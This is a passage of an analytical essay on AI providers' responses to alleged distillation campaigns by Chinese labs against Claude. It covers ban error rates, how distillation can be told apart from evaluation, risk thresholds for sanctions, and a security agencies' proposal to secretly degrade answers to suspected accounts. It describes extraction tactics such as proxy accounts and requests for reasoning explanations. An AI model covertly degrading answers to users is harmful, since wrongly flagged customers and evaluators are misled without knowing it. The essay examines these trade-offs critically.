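The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that are wrongly banned. Even with an exact count of wrong bans, it could not be calculated from Anthropic's figures, which do not include the number of legitimate accounts. The figures are also of little use for assessing distillation, which accounts for a small part of the bans. Even if Anthropic banned all of the almost 25,000 accounts in its June letter about Alibaba, they would make up only about 0.2% of its bans in that half-year.

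A provider could measure its errors more directly by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the customers appealed. If they examined 2,000 bans and found 60 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate would still depend on reviewers recognising honest customers, which is difficult when the dispute is about intent.

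### The dispute over intent

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said Anthropic "judged" the 16 million exchanges in its February disclosure to be distillation attempts. Anthropic had to make a judgment because the same traffic could come from a company evaluating a rival's model, or from its staff using the model in their work.

Evaluating models can take as many exchanges as a reported distillation campaign. A team that compares ten models on 3,000 questions, with five attempts at each, has 150,000 answers to grade. Grading them all with Claude would take about as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English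 across a wide variety of tasks. A benchmark with 2,000 questions in 50 languages would have about as many prompts and a similar range.

Ordinary work could explain an even larger total. If 500 developers each gave a coding agent four 50-step tasks a day, they would send 13 million requests in 130 working days, about as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. MiniMax reportedly used Claude Code for internal development, so some of its traffic may have been ordinary work.

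Concealment is weaker evidence of distillation than it may seem. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that only wanted to evaluate it would also have needed a proxy service or a false registration.

Some requests are harder to explain as evaluation. DeepSeek asked for explanations of finished answers and for alternative responses to politically sensitive questions. An evaluator has little use for either, because it mainly wants to know whether an answer is right. These requests support Anthropic's conclusion better than the size of the campaign does.

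The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot issued a denial in July, but it concerned only one model, Kimi K3. In September, none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A company facing possible sanctions may have legal reasons to say nothing, so silence does not show that the allegations are true.

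Many critics have focused on the accusers' own conduct. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' methods differed from their own use of other people's work, but received no answer before publication. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably sceptical reaction online and among industry watchers. This criticism affects how much sympathy the providers deserve, but not whether the accounts were collecting training data.

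Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* supports sanctions but concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a campaign improved a model. A strong new model from an accused company therefore does not prove that distillation produced it. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that distillers mostly receive the kind of output any legitimate user could get. It considers the best argument that distillation steals trade secrets to be that methods such as coordinated proxy accounts reveal more than an ordinary customer could learn.

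Providers respond that they judged the whole pattern of use rather than single requests. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had "high confidence" that the three labs were conducting distillation attacks at scale. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says it could follow the process from data generation to launch. This is better evidence of purpose than a traffic pattern alone, though outsiders cannot check it.

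A provider can close an account without proving distillation, because a false registration or use from an unsupported country breaks the rules whatever the purpose. Proof of purpose matters more when the provider accuses a company in public or a government imposes penalties. Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in activity against US security or foreign-policy interests. A company listed by mistake could lose its supply of advanced chips.

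### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can respond to a flag in several ways, and the evidence it needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose acting against a campaign account brings a benefit *B*, and acting against a legitimate one does harm *C*. If *p* is the probability that the account belongs to a campaign, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that

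*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

The ratios in the next table are invented, but the order of the first four responses is plausible.

| Response | Harm to a legitimate customer | *C* ÷ *B* | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Loss of some privacy | 0.02 | 2% |
| Identity check | A delay, and the disclosure of personal documents | 0.1 | 9% |
| Lower usage limit | Slower work until the provider lifts the limit | 0.5 | 33% |
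| Suspension | No access until an appeal succeeds | 20 | 95% |

In the earlier example, an account that reached its limit on the first day had a 16% probability of belonging to a campaign, which is enough to justify an identity check. If the account also had a high template share, the probability was 49% assuming the signals were correlated, which is enough to justify lowering its limit. Assuming the signals were independent gave 91%, but even that would not justify suspending the account.

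Human review does the least harm but takes the most work. Reviewing the 121,360 flags in the first example at 15 minutes each would take about 30,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 17 reviewers. Reviewers may also have to read confidential text, which a business customer's contract might not allow.

Identity checks move some of the work to the customer. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a third party's comparison of two versions of an Anthropic help page, shows that the company was introducing these checks for a few uses and might require them for access to certain capabilities. Most honest people can pass, but some lack suitable documents or are unwilling to hand them over. If 3% of the 99,760 wrongly flagged customers could not or would not comply, about 3,000 would lose access. Identity checks also cannot clear an organisation whose legitimate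 use looks like distillation, because its identity was never in doubt.

Lowering a flagged account's daily limit is easy to reverse and reduces what a campaign can collect while the provider investigates. The effect on honest customers depends on how heavily they use the service. At 50 exchanges a day, a person who asks 20 questions would notice no difference, while a developer with four 50-step agent tasks could finish only one. The developer is also much more likely to be flagged.

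Suspending an account stops all collection through it, along with any legitimate use. If the account supplies the model behind a medical booking service, patients can lose that service because of a decision about a company they may never have heard of. A provider could reduce the damage by giving established businesses notice and letting them keep limited access during an appeal. It would have less reason to do this for a day-old account with a false registration.

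### Altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI propose subtly altering the answers, which carries a different kind of risk. According to SecureWorld, the changes could include less detailed reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could move to another route. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the proposal as covering only "high-confidence" malicious requests. The advisory's executive summary refers to "suspected" ones and does not set a probability.

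The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on how the model's responses are changed. A customer who wants a contract summary may lose nothing if the wording varies, but less thorough reasoning is riskier. If it lowered the accuracy of a company's contract checks from 95% to 90%, 10,000 checks would contain 500 more errors, and the company would probably blame the model's ordinary limitations.

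The customer would also have no reason to appeal. A suspended customer knows immediately, but The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers with no way of knowing. The mistake could last much longer. Suppose altered answers do a tenth as much harm per day as a suspension. If a wrong suspension lasts a week and altered answers continue for 200 days, the altered answers do almost three times as much harm. If the benefit were the same as for suspension, the minimum probability would rise from 95% to about 98%.

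Distillers may be more likely than honest customers to notice when a provider alters its model's answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect defensive countermeasures. A small business that uses a model to answer customers' questions rarely has anything comparable. The distillers might therefore move their requests elsewhere while the business keeps using the altered answers.

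Altered answers have one advantage over a ban, which is that an operator who does not notice them may spend weeks collecting inferior data instead of opening another account. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. If they work, such safeguards would greatly reduce the harm to customers flagged by mistake, but Anthropic has not published evidence that they do.

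The agencies want providers to make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators by telling them about any changes to the answers they receive. This works only if the provider knows who they are. An independent evaluator may use an ordinary account to see what ordinary customers receive, and this traffic can look like a distillation campaign. If the provider secretly altered the answers, the evaluator could publish a score that was too low and mislead readers who relied on it.

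SecureWorld raises a wider harm. Now that the recommendation is public, legitimate heavy users may reasonably wonder whether a provider has secretly downgraded their answers. A provider could offer some reassurance by publishing how many accounts receive altered answers, how often independent reviewers examine those decisions, and how long an alteration can last without a new review. It could also notify customers after clearing them, so they can recheck any work they did with the altered answers.
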